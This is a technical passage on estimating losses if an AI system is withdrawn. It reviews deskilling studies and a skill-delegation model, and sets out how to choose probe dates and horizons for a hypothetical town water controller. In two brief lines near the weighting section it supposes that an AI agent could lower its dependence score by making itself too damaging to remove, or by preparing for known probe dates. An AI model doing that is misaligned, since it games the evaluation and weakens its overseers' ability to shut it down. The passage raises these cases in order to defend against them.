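An analyst who simulates the removal of an AI system in year five needs a rule for how people's ability to manage without it changes over those five years. The best evidence would come from comparing similar groups who lost the same system after using it for different lengths of time. None of the studies below has that design. Most cover a single removal, after between ten minutes and roughly a year of use.

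The loss after a removal can have three sources. *Interrupted work* is the disruption of switching to another way of working, as when a programmer loses a chatbot halfway through a task. It can be severe on the first day and gone within a week, and it doesn't require years of prior use. *Faded skill* means people can do less on their own than they could if the system had never arrived, because they have forgotten things or never learned them. *Dismantled alternatives* are the staff, equipment and suppliers an organisation gave up because it no longer needed them. A measurement of one of these losses is poor evidence about the other two.

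### Students and other learners

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment in which students at a high school were given help from GPT-4 with their maths and then had it taken away. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the school was in Turkey, and nearly 1,000 students took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. One version, GPT Base, worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another, GPT Tutor, had instructions meant to protect learning and gave hints instead of direct answers.

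According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in downes.ca's *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, students did 48% better with GPT Base and 127% better with GPT Tutor while they had access. After losing access, the GPT Base students did 17% worse than students who had never had it. GPT Tutor avoided much or all of this harm. *The enrichment paradox* describes the decline as eliminated, while Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, describe it as partly mitigated.

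The students who never had GPT-4 represent the never-built world, so the 17% is a net loss. But the GPT Base students may have learned less of the new material than the other students without forgetting any maths. Such a loss can grow in a simulation even if nobody's skill declines, because people in the never-built world keep improving.

Liu and colleagues found losses after sessions of only 10 to 15 minutes. They ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the two experiments on fractions, the AI was GPT-5, preloaded with the correct answers, and the researchers removed it without warning before the last three problems.

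| Task | Correct after losing the AI | Correct without ever having it |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |

The first experiment probably overstates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but participants with the AI could pass this test by copying its answers. The second experiment used an unaided test at the start instead, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

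How people used the AI also seems to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% of participants who mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems without it. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison does not prove that asking for answers caused the difference.

Few adults would forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes, so the loss more likely reflects missed practice, the disruption of losing the AI, and less willingness to try. In the first experiment, people who had lost the AI skipped 20% of the problems, compared with 11% in the other group. The difference was smaller and not statistically significant in the second experiment. Participants' pay did not depend on their answers, so people with more at stake might have tried harder.

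Smaller studies of learners have found similar effects. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers, in which those with AI access were worse at understanding, reading and debugging code. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. The people who asked may have been weaker to begin with. They also solved an average of 0.22 more puzzles a minute with the AI than they later did alone, so an analyst who estimates fallback capacity from records of assisted work could overestimate it.

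### Doctors who already had the skill

Experienced workers are a better comparison for the town's operators, who knew how to run the plant before the controller was installed. The best-known study of such workers concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

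Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI to mark possible growths on the screen. They compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations with the AI in place. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The AI was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

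| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the earlier period is a fair stand-in for the never-built world, the gross loss is 25.3 − 22.4 = 2.9 points and the net loss is 6.0. The benefit forgone is then negative, meaning the doctors did worse with the AI than they would have if it had never arrived. That is possible, but the later patients could also have had fewer adenomas, which would produce the same figures.

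The mix of patients may have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, early in the second period, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for recorded differences, Budzyń and colleagues still found 31% lower odds of detecting an adenoma. They had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Detection rates also fell furthest at the centres where they were initially highest, which can happen by chance after an unusually good period.

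*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) raises another objection, that secondary measures of detection did not decline significantly. The average number of adenomas per examination did fall by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, although this could be chance. The objection is stronger for advanced adenomas, whose average barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter under the same title as the original study, suggest that doctors might be moving their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel lining. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials.

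*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that removed the AI altogether. The trial followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

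| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after removal differed significantly from its results before the AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may disappear once doctors stop using AI. In their trial, the average gap between examinations with AI and examinations after removal was about four months for experienced doctors and about six months for the others. A dip that lasted only the first few weeks would therefore be hard to see.

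The trial does not rule out a lasting loss either. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of up to 24% in the odds of detection. That would lower their detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%, a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland. These doctors also gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors had more than a year to improve on their own, which could hide a loss of skill. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer examinations after the removal.

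Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues. Doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline after the AI was introduced, and the doctors with the highest rates continued to improve. This is the longest record of unaided performance among these studies, although doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, has only one main study of skill retention, the paper by Budzyń and colleagues. Sánchez concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting skill losses are, and the Norwegian results support that caution.

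### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns, and the service returned about four weeks later. Two groups of researchers measured the effect using data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Both used *difference in differences*, which subtracts the change in countries without a ban from the change in Italy over the same period. Those countries stand in for the kept world, so the method estimates a gross loss.

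Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared the first four working days of the ban with four working days the week before, using data on more than 36,000 programmers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. Experienced programmers' overall output did not change systematically, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the ban, and the quality of their work rose.

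An earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that the chance of a programmer releasing software fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky say the 2024 version supersedes it, so the reported drop is a poor basis for a loss curve.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period, from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. Among 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal, losing ChatGPT reduced code output by 6.4% and "skill acquisition", measured by the use of new programming languages, by 8.4%. When access returned, code reviews and discussions increased by 9.6%.

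Losing an AI could have slowed learning here even though having one slowed it in the Turkish school. The students used GPT-4 to avoid practising the skill the exam tested, while programmers may have used ChatGPT to get started in an unfamiliar language. Bonabi and colleagues measured whether programmers used a new language, which a person can do with an AI's help without mastering it.

The two studies of the ban also disagree about output. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short because software projects have longer cycles of design, coding and testing. If so, the loss grew over the first few weeks instead of fading as people adapted. But the studies also used different comparison countries and measured output differently, and Easter fell within the ban.

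In either case, the programmers lost only one product. They could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, and other chatbots such as Claude and Bard. Some could also get around the ban with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. Losing every AI tool might do much more harm. ChatGPT had also been available for only about four months, which left little time for skills to fade or for employers to get rid of alternatives. The ban therefore mainly shows the effects of interrupted work. This is even more true of a chatbot outage that lasts a few hours.

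### Pilots and dismantled alternatives

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, so they might be a good place to look for slow losses. *The enrichment paradox* reports that pilots fly by hand for only 5 to 15 minutes per flight, and that 38–44% failed basic simulator tests of situational awareness, which means knowing where the aircraft is, what it is doing and what will happen next.

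The paper concludes that pilots keep their hand-flying skills but lose the mental skills that automation has taken over. One of the two papers it cites for this, by Haslbeck and Hoermann, has a title that suggests the opposite about hand-flying: "flight deck automation erodes fine-motor flying skills among airline pilots". Budzyń and his co-authors cite the same paper as evidence that automation has weakened manual skills. A modeller should check the original flight tests before relying on either account. Even a reliable failure rate would be a single measurement taken after many years of automation, so it would not show how quickly the skill had declined.

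None of these studies measured a withdrawal after the alternatives had been dismantled. The Turkish school still had its teachers, the doctors had their ordinary equipment, and the programmers had the tools they used before ChatGPT. The data include nothing like the water plant's worst problem, which was that the operators had left and the valves had seized.

*AI Debris* explains how such a loss could arise. Staff leave and take their unwritten knowledge with them. Managers redesign procedures and performance targets around the AI, which makes the old way of working harder to restore. The remaining staff may lose confidence in their own judgement. The paper does not measure any of these losses.

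### A model of skill and delegation

*The enrichment paradox*, by Jeongju Park, Musu Kim and Sekyung Han, turns the idea of fading skill into a mathematical model. H is people's ability to do the work themselves, and D is the share of the work they delegate to AI. Both run from 0 to 1. A is the AI's ability on the same scale, which the paper calls K. The model has one equation for the change in each quantity over time:

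dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(A − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

The four terms work as follows:

- **Learning, α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D).** People learn from the share of work they still do, 1 − D. Learning is slow for people who know almost nothing, because H + ε is small, and slow again near mastery, because 1 − H is small. The constant ε, set at 0.01, allows people to start again from zero. The learning rate α sets the overall speed.
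- **Forgetting, βHD.** People lose ability in proportion to how much they have and how much they delegate. The forgetting rate is β.
- **Adoption, γ(A − H)(1 − D)D.** Delegation grows when the AI is better than the people and shrinks when it is worse. It changes slowly when almost nobody or almost everybody delegates. The constant γ determines how strongly people respond to the difference in ability.
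- **Social pressure, δD(1 − D)D̄.** People delegate more when others do. D̄ is the average level of delegation, and δ is the strength of the pressure.

In the paper's equations, delegating more can lower people's ability, which makes the AI look better by comparison and leads them to delegate even more. With the baseline values of α = 0.05 and β = 0.03, someone with an ability of 0.8 loses skill once they delegate more than about a quarter of their work.

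When A is below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes. Depending on where they start, people either keep all their skill and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and lose all their skill. The threshold near 0.85 comes from a simulation that adds random differences between 100 people and runs for 200 steps. People's average ability stayed above 0.80 when the AI's ability was below 0.80. It ended at 0.59 with an AI ability of 0.85, at 0.16 with 0.90, and at about 0.05 with 0.95. When the other settings were changed, the threshold ranged from roughly 0.82 to 0.92.

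Park, Kim and Han also simulated a rule that makes people do part of the work without AI. The AI's ability was 0.90, and people's ability started at about 0.8.

| Required unaided work | Final ability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

With 20% practice, people end up with 92% more ability than with none, but they still lose more than half of their original ability. In a separate simulation, making the AI unavailable a quarter of the time raised final ability from 0.127 to 0.346, because people had to practise during the failures. These figures don't include the harm caused by the failures.

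The first equation also gives a simple rule for how much practice is enough. When ability is low, learning adds roughly α(1 − D)H and forgetting removes βDH. Leaving aside the small contribution of ε, ability can grow from a low level only if the share of work people do themselves is greater than

β / (α + β)

With the baseline values, the break-even point is 37.5%, so 20% practice would not be enough by itself. It probably works better in the simulation because of a setting called scope. The paper sets scope at 0.7 to represent an AI that can do about 70% of the tasks, but leaves it out of the printed equations. If people always do the other 30%, also doing 20% of the AI's 70% brings their total to 44%, above the break-even point. For a system like the water controller that does all the work, a 20% rule would slow the loss of skill but not prevent it.

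### How slow is recovery?

After the AI is removed, D is zero and only the learning term remains. Solving the equation gives the time people need to get from no ability to a level h:

t = ln[(h + ε) / (ε(1 − h))] / (α(1 + ε))

For h = 0.5, recovery takes about 92 units of time. The paper gives roughly 2,000 units for the same recovery in its supplement, and warns in its discussion that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. Neither figure follows from the equation with the baseline values. With full delegation, ability takes about 92 units to fall from 0.8 to 0.05, so recovery and loss take similar amounts of time in this model.

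The model still supports a weaker warning, that a simulation which assumes steady recovery could underestimate how much people lose early on. Recovery starts slowly because people need some skill to learn more. After 46 of the 92 units needed to reach 0.5, ability is only about 0.08. The baseline simulation doesn't specify whether a unit is a week, a month or a year, so the analyst needs separate evidence to convert units into calendar time.

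### Testing the model against its data

To estimate how fast people forget, Park, Kim and Han take the size of a decline and the time it took, and calculate

β = −ln(1 − decline) / time

They do this for four types of work.

| Work | Decline used | Time | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Colonoscopy | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week |
| Finding one's way with GPS | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month |
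| Flying an airliner | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month |

Each rate comes from a single observation. One adjustable number can always match one observation, so these fits cannot show that the curve has the right shape, as the paper acknowledges. For example, suppose the AI caused the colonoscopy detection rate to fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. Three curves fit that drop equally well but give very different rates after a year. The rate would still be 22.4% if the loss happened once and then stopped, about 10% if it continued at the same proportional rate, as in the formula, and about 2% if it continued in a straight line.

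The observations are also questionable measures of forgetting. The 17% for school maths is a difference between groups of students, and may reflect less learning. The 30% for navigation is an estimate based on a correlation between GPS use and spatial memory. For pilots, the paper treats a 38% failure rate as a 38% loss of ability, but a pilot who just misses the pass mark has not lost all ability. The colonoscopy estimate assumes continuous use of AI, although the doctors used it in only 53% of examinations after it arrived. If forgetting depends on how much people delegate, the true β could be nearly twice as high.

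The paper's main test fits the first equation to a larger dataset of 102 maths results from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, covering 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. It uses internet adoption in each country to represent delegation. With three adjustable numbers, the model explains 94.6% of the variation in scores. Two simpler curves explain slightly more but need 16 and 30 adjustable numbers, and the model does better than both on a standard measure that penalises extra numbers.

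However, a good fit does not show that technology caused the decline. Internet access differs from handing maths to an AI, and nearly all of the period came before ChatGPT. The average score in OECD countries, which are mostly wealthy, fell from 500 to 489 between 2003 and 2018, then to 472 in 2022. About 60% of the decline came between the last two tests, when the pandemic closed schools. Park, Kim and Han point out that the pandemic cannot explain the earlier fall, but they also mention changes in curricula, population and economic conditions, and accept that the data cannot establish a cause. PISA also never measured what happened after students lost the technology, so it cannot show whether recovery is slow.

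The threshold is still a prediction, and Park, Kim and Han describe it as a hypothesis that needs long-term studies. They estimate AI ability by dividing a model's benchmark scores by those of human experts, which gives 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. If a threshold near 0.85 applied broadly, the strongest models would have passed it years ago, and heavy users should be losing unaided skill quickly. The Norwegian trial found no such rapid loss, although it tested a specialised AI that did only part of the doctors' work.

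### What a modeller can use

The evidence supports different assumptions for each source of loss.

| Source of loss | Longest relevant evidence | Reasonable assumption | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted work | Four-week ban, about four months after launch | A fall in output of between zero and about 6% when substitutes remain | Loss of all AI tools, or of one in use for years |
| Skill people never learned | Four classroom sessions | Unaided scores 8–23% lower at the first test | Whether later practice closes the difference |
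| Skill that experienced workers lose | Three years of AI use; several months after removal | No lasting loss, or a moderate fall within months | Any growth in the loss over several years |
| Dismantled alternatives | No measured losses | None from these studies | How fast organisations give them up and how long rebuilding takes |

These ranges apply only to the people and tasks studied. A 6% fall in programmers' output doesn't predict the loss at a power station, and an 8–23% difference in test scores doesn't mean that an organisation would lose the same share of its work.

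For experienced workers, the analyst could run each removal branch with three versions of the skill curve. In the first, unaided skill stays constant. In the second, it falls by a fifth in the first three months and then levels off. In the third, it keeps falling at the same proportional rate. If an action looks dangerous only in the third version, the result depends on a curve that nobody has observed, and the analyst should report this along with the loss. The analyst could test recovery the same way, with skill returning within a few months of removal, which is consistent with the Norwegian results, or slowly at first, as in Park, Kim and Han's model.

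The analyst should plot the loss from interrupted work as a separate curve, starting on the day of removal, and vary which substitutes remain, since the Italian programmers kept most of theirs. Multiplying this loss by the number of years people have used the system would be wrong, because neither study of the ban measured how the loss changes with longer use.

When alternatives have been dismantled, an organisation's own records of its staff, equipment and suppliers are more useful than a general forgetting rate. A plant with no operators left can't be run by hand, however slowly individual operators forget. The invented loss figures for the town grow sharply over five years mostly because of changes like these, and the published studies provide no measured curve for them.

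## How far ahead to probe and how to weight the dates

Nobody has measured how removal losses grow over several years, so the analyst has to choose which future dates to examine and how much weight to give each one. For the waterworks, plausible choices give charges from 20 to 2,000 units.

### Two horizons

The latest probe date determines how long people can spend losing their fallback capacity before the removal, and the recovery window determines how long they have to rebuild it afterwards. If the analyst removes the controller at week 260 and follows the town for another 52 weeks, the world model has to run for 312 weeks.

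Robot engineers make a similar distinction. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that let a robot's ordinary controller act only while a simpler backup could still bring the robot to safety. In one method, called gatekeeper, engineers separately limit how long the ordinary controller may run before the backup takes over and how long the backup has to reach safety. In a simulated hallway, the limits were 10 and 12 seconds.

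A town changes more slowly, so the analyst has to work out both horizons from how long changes take there. The timings below are invented.

| Process | Timing | Horizon it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Unused valves seize | About week 156 | Latest probe date |
| Last trained operator leaves | Week 230 | Latest probe date |
| Replacing the valves | 14 weeks | Recovery window |
| Hiring and training operators | 36 weeks | Recovery window |

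The latest probe date should fall after fallback capacity has stopped shrinking, here after week 230. Gradual skill loss has no such end date, but if people lose a constant share β of their remaining skill each period, 95% of it is gone after about 3/β periods. At the rates fitted in *The enrichment paradox*, that would take about three years for colonoscopy and 125 years for flying, though each rate is based on a single observation. If a skill fades as slowly as the flying estimate suggests, retirement will reduce fallback capacity much sooner than forgetting will.

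The recovery window depends on which jobs can overlap. Recovery takes 14 + 36 = 50 weeks if new operators have to train on working valves, but only 36 if they can train elsewhere while engineers replace the valves. For a system whose backup is to brake, *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) similarly requires a planning horizon longer than the stopping time.

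A window slightly shorter than the recovery time misses little of the loss if service recovers at a steady rate. A window covering a fraction f of the recovery time captures 1 − (1 − f)² of the loss, or about 94% when f is three-quarters. The same window can miss much more if recovery starts slowly. If service is still below the never-built level when the window ends, the analyst should extend the window or report the loss as a minimum.

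### Where to put the dates

Probes at evenly spaced dates can miss short periods of danger. Suppose the installers scrap the town's manual control panel in week 110, and a replacement arrives in week 150. Annual probes at weeks 104 and 156 would both find a working panel and miss the 40 weeks in which nobody could run the plant by hand.

It is better to place one date just before and one just after each event that could change fallback capacity. Besides retirements and scrapped equipment, these events include the end of a supplier's support, the expiry of a contract, and the day another service starts to rely on the system. If an AI agent has a shutdown timer, its deadline is another such event. Comparing the losses at each pair of dates also shows which event caused a jump, so the town knows what to postpone. Between events, where change is gradual, a few dates are enough.

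The analyst should add some random dates as well, to catch events that nobody listed. An agent trying to lower its score would also find it harder to prepare for these dates.

### Expected loss, worst case and tail average

Each probe date stands for a period, and its weight is the chance that the removal happens in that period. Suppose the town has a 0.01 chance of losing the controller in the first 4 weeks, 0.05 in the rest of the first year and 0.14 in the following four years. That leaves a 0.80 chance of keeping it for all five years. These figures cover every cause, including bans and bankruptcies, so they are higher than the 1% a year used earlier for breakdowns alone.

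With the net dependence losses calculated earlier, the expected charge is

0.01 × 5 + 0.05 × 400 + 0.14 × 2,000 ≈ 300

The figure of 300 uses the loss at the end of each period, which is too high for removals that happen sooner. If losses only rise over time, using the loss at the start of each period gives a lower limit of about 56. More probe dates would narrow the gap.

The worst case is the largest loss at any date, which is 2,000. A *tail average* lies between the expected loss and the worst case. The analyst chooses a share q of the probability and averages the losses over the worst cases that make up that share. The worst 20% of cases are exactly those in which the town loses the controller, so their average is 300 / 0.20 = 1,500. The worst 10% all involve removal at week 260, so their average is 2,000.

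| Way of combining the dates | Probing to week 260 | Stopping at week 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 300 | 20 |
| Average of the worst 20% | 1,500 | 100 |
| Average of the worst 10% | 2,000 | 200 |
| Worst case | 2,000 | 400 |

An analyst who stopped at week 52 would miss 93% of the expected charge and 80% of the worst case, and reweighting the earlier dates could not make up for the missing ones.

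The expected loss is the natural measure for costs that a town can spread over time or insure against, but it depends heavily on probabilities that nobody knows well. If the last period's chance of removal were 0.05 instead of 0.14, the charge would fall from 300 to 120. The worst case needs no probabilities, but it gives a removal that will almost certainly never happen the same weight as one that probably will, and adding dates can raise it but never lower it. A tail average is a reasonable compromise for losses that a town could not easily absorb, provided the analyst chooses q before seeing the results.

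All of these figures use the average loss at each date, but the simulations produce a range of losses for each one. To include that variation as well as the differences between dates, the analyst can pool all the samples, weighted by the probability of their dates, before taking a tail average. With the recovery ranges used earlier, the worst loss at week 260 was 4,118, about twice the average.

Realistic probabilities have another drawback, because deliberate removals become rarer as dependence grows. If growing dependence cut the chance of removal in the last four years from 0.14 to 0.01, the expected charge would fall from 300 to 40, although the town would be just as dependent. An AI agent could therefore lower its score by making its work too damaging to remove. The analyst should fix the weights in advance and never reduce them on the grounds that a removal would do too much damage.

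### When to stop adding dates

A simple bound shows how much expected loss the analyst could be leaving out:

omitted charge ≤ largest possible loss × chance of removal after the last probe date

The town's largest possible loss is 5,200 units, which is a year without any service. After week 52, there is still a 0.14 chance of removal in the period under study, so later dates can add at most 728 units to the expected charge. The charge so far is only 20, so the analyst should continue probing. The later dates turn out to add 280, which brings the full expected charge to 300. To bring the bound below 30 units, a tenth of that total, the remaining chance of removal would have to be under 0.6%.

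The bound covers only the expected charge. To rule out a worse case after the last date, the analyst has to show that fallback capacity has stopped shrinking or that no larger loss is possible.

The rule works if the town plans to close the plant after week 260. Otherwise, because no controller lasts forever, the 0.80 chance of keeping the controller for five years is also the chance that the town loses it later. The bound at week 260 is then 0.80 × 5,200 = 4,160. If the actual loss stays at 2,000, the omitted charge is 0.80 × 2,000 = 1,600, more than five times what the analyst has counted.

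If removal continues at the same average rate, about 4.4% a year, the bound takes about 115 years to fall below 30 units. With a safer controller that has a 1% annual chance of removal, it takes over 500 years, so the analyst would have to simulate a more reliable system for longer.

Discounting makes distant losses count for less. At 3% a year, the 115 years become about 70, but a loss of 2,000 units in year 50 counts as only 456. A steep discount can bring back the original problem. For example, at 1% a week, the expected charge for the first five years falls from 300 to about 32. A town may have good reasons to discount money, but needing to finish a simulation is a poor reason to discount future residents' water supply.

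Separating sudden removals from planned ones is more honest. The analyst can simulate a planned retirement with the notice period that the town expects. For sudden removals, the analyst can report the expected loss per year once the loss from a removal has levelled off. If the chance of a sudden removal is 4.4% a year and the loss is 2,000 units, each further year adds about 87 units of expected loss. The town can compare this with the 1,040 units it gains from the controller each year.

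### The return of long-range uncertainty

Engineers adopted short horizons because long forecasts are unreliable, and probing five years ahead seems to reintroduce that problem. Dalrymple and colleagues note that long-horizon guarantees are hard to derive from tests, because the inputs a system receives tend to change over time. They expect powerful AI to speed up this change by creating new situations. *Reduced-Order Models* (2026) puts the certified horizon of classical engineering models at tens of seconds, and describes the longer horizons of learned models as "empirical, not certified".

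Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, give a bound on how fast errors compound in models that represent the world as a network:

e_k ≤ L^k e₀ + ε (L^k − 1) / (L − 1)

Here e₀ is the error in the starting state, e_k is the error after k steps, and ε is the largest new error one step can add. L is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the existing error. The formula comes from multiplying the existing error by L and adding ε at each step. When L is 1, the second term becomes kε.

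Suppose service is normally worth 100 units, the starting state is exact, and each week adds at most 0.1 units of error to the service forecast.

| Weekly effect on existing errors | Bound at week 4 | Bound at week 52 | Bound at week 260 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow by 1% | 0.4 | 6.8 | 123 |
| Stay the same | 0.4 | 5.2 | 26 |
| Shrink by 5% | 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

If errors grow by 1% a week, the bound is useless by week 260. Where errors grow, better precision adds little time. In the table's first row, a model ten times as accurate would reach the same error only about 230 weeks later. In *Certified World Models*, Wang (2026) derives the same three patterns for models with built-in symmetries.

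Song and Cai also show that two kinds of error can make each other grow. A model of the town might make errors about staffing and about which services depend on the controller. Suppose each kind would shrink by 2% a week on its own, but also adds 3% of its size to the other each week. Together they then grow by 1% a week. This matters for withdrawal analysis because new dependencies appear throughout the simulated years.

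The bound describes the worst case, and real errors can be much smaller, so calculating an amplification factor doesn't replace measuring the error. Song and Cai tested seven types of network with 50 nodes each. The fully connected network had by far the highest estimated amplification factor, about 225, but the smallest error after 32 steps. In another type, with a factor of only 24, all three runs diverged.

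Measurements vary widely between models and settings. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested models on a simulated company, scoring their forecasts of its cash, customers and unresolved problems out of 100. A model that fed its predictions back into itself scored 92.2 one step ahead and 72.2 ten steps ahead. Their best model, which predicted all ten steps in a single pass, fell from 93.8 to 81.7 over the same range. A forecast that nothing would change scored 90.1 at one step and 59.2 at ten.

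They also planted a false claim that the company was losing an extra $5,000 a week. The self-feeding model lost 11.1 points on average as a result, while the best model lost only 1.7. In another test, they split the company's future into branches such as rapid growth and cost cutting. Only the best model's forecasts reliably followed the actions in each branch. An analyst needs this ability to compare a world where something is removed with one where it was never built.

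In *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models* (2026), the best intensive care model's error rose from 8.52 to 10.28 over eight steps of predicting from its own outputs, while two other methods diverged. Simulations of society may be harder. In *Coupling Macro Dynamics and Micro States for Long-Horizon Social Simulation* (2026), all the existing methods got worse when they ran past their usual length, though a new method held up better. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that most benchmarks test a single horizon and do not show how performance declines as the horizon lengthens. The analyst should use past records to measure that decline for the town's own model.

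Fallback capacity may be easier to forecast than these tests suggest. If the town hires no new operators, predicting that none will remain in twenty years is easier than predicting how many will remain in three. Similarly, in *SmallWorlds*, prediction error for a spinning object fell later in the rollout, probably because the object had come to rest. The analyst also needs only the spread of likely outcomes in year five, not the exact sequence of events. *World Models with Predictable Long-Horizon Marginals* (2026) shows that, for some simulated systems, researchers can estimate how far a model's long-run statistics will be from the truth without running the model that long. In one test, training that put more weight on long-run statistics cut the long-run error by a factor of 6.6 but made short-term predictions somewhat worse.

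Short horizons also cause failures that better prediction cannot prevent. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, gave a robot planner a perfect simulator but let it look only five steps ahead. It succeeded in 92% of trials when its target was five steps away and in 41% when the target was twenty steps away. When the planner used a learned model and replanned as it went, it succeeded in 30% of trials with a short horizon, 47% when it looked as far as the goal, and 76% when an expert's demonstration supplied nearby intermediate targets.

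### A recurring check

The town can also use an intermediate target: it should always be able to lose the controller safely. Call a situation *removable* if sudden removal would keep service above the safety floor and let it recover within the chosen window. The check then has three steps:

1. Before installation, confirm that the situation will be removable as soon as the controller starts work.
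2. Before approving each further quarter, confirm that the situation will stay removable throughout it, whatever the listed disturbances do.
3. If that fails, restore the missing capacity first or return the plant to manual operation now.

If the situation is removable at the start, and every approved quarter keeps it that way, then by induction it is removable at the end of every quarter. Each decision needs a forecast of 13 weeks plus the 52-week recovery window, or 65 weeks instead of 312. If a check fails, the situation is still removable at that point, so the town can still get out safely. The sixty monthly renewals described earlier did not give this protection, because they tested only the water.

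Control engineers have long used this kind of argument. In *model predictive control*, a controller plans a limited number of steps ahead, carries out the first part and then plans again. The design has *recursive feasibility* if having a safe plan now guarantees having one at the next step. *Safety-Aware Dimension Selection for Reduced-Order Model Predictive Control* (2026) gives a version in which the controller follows the rest of its last approved plan if it cannot find a new safe one. That plan ends in a set of states where a fixed controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The proof assumes that the real system behaves exactly like the model.

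That final set of states is essential because, as *Policy Library CBF* (2026) points out, a forecast of safety over a limited time does not by itself guarantee that a safe choice will exist later. For the town, a plant with enough operators, spare parts and trainees to carry on by hand would be a sufficient backup, but two weeks' supply of bottled water would not, because it runs out.

The town cannot choose when its supplier goes bankrupt, so its check has to cover every week of the coming quarter. A robot's safety software, by contrast, decides when to switch to the backup, and gatekeeper searches for a suitable moment. In the hallway test reviewed by Kim and colleagues, gatekeeper left the ordinary controller in charge 87.5% of the time and reached the goal. Two methods that were less flexible about when to switch left the ordinary controller in charge 55.3% and 28.8% of the time and did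 not reach the goal.

Some useful work would still fail such a strict check. Replacing the manual valves, for example, might leave the town unable to run the plant by hand for eight weeks. *Filtering for Liveness* (van Wijk, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies a looser requirement, under which a system may leave a set of states if it returns within a time limit T. Its example is a drone that may fly out of sight of its positioning beacons for a while. The paper proves that a system can keep returning on time exactly when every state in the set allows a return to the set within T. The proof is again by induction, since each return puts the system in a position to make the next one.

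The town could allow the eight weeks on the same basis, but it would risk losing the controller during that time. At 4.4% a year, the chance is about 0.7%. With a loss of 2,000 units, this adds about 14 units to the expected charge.

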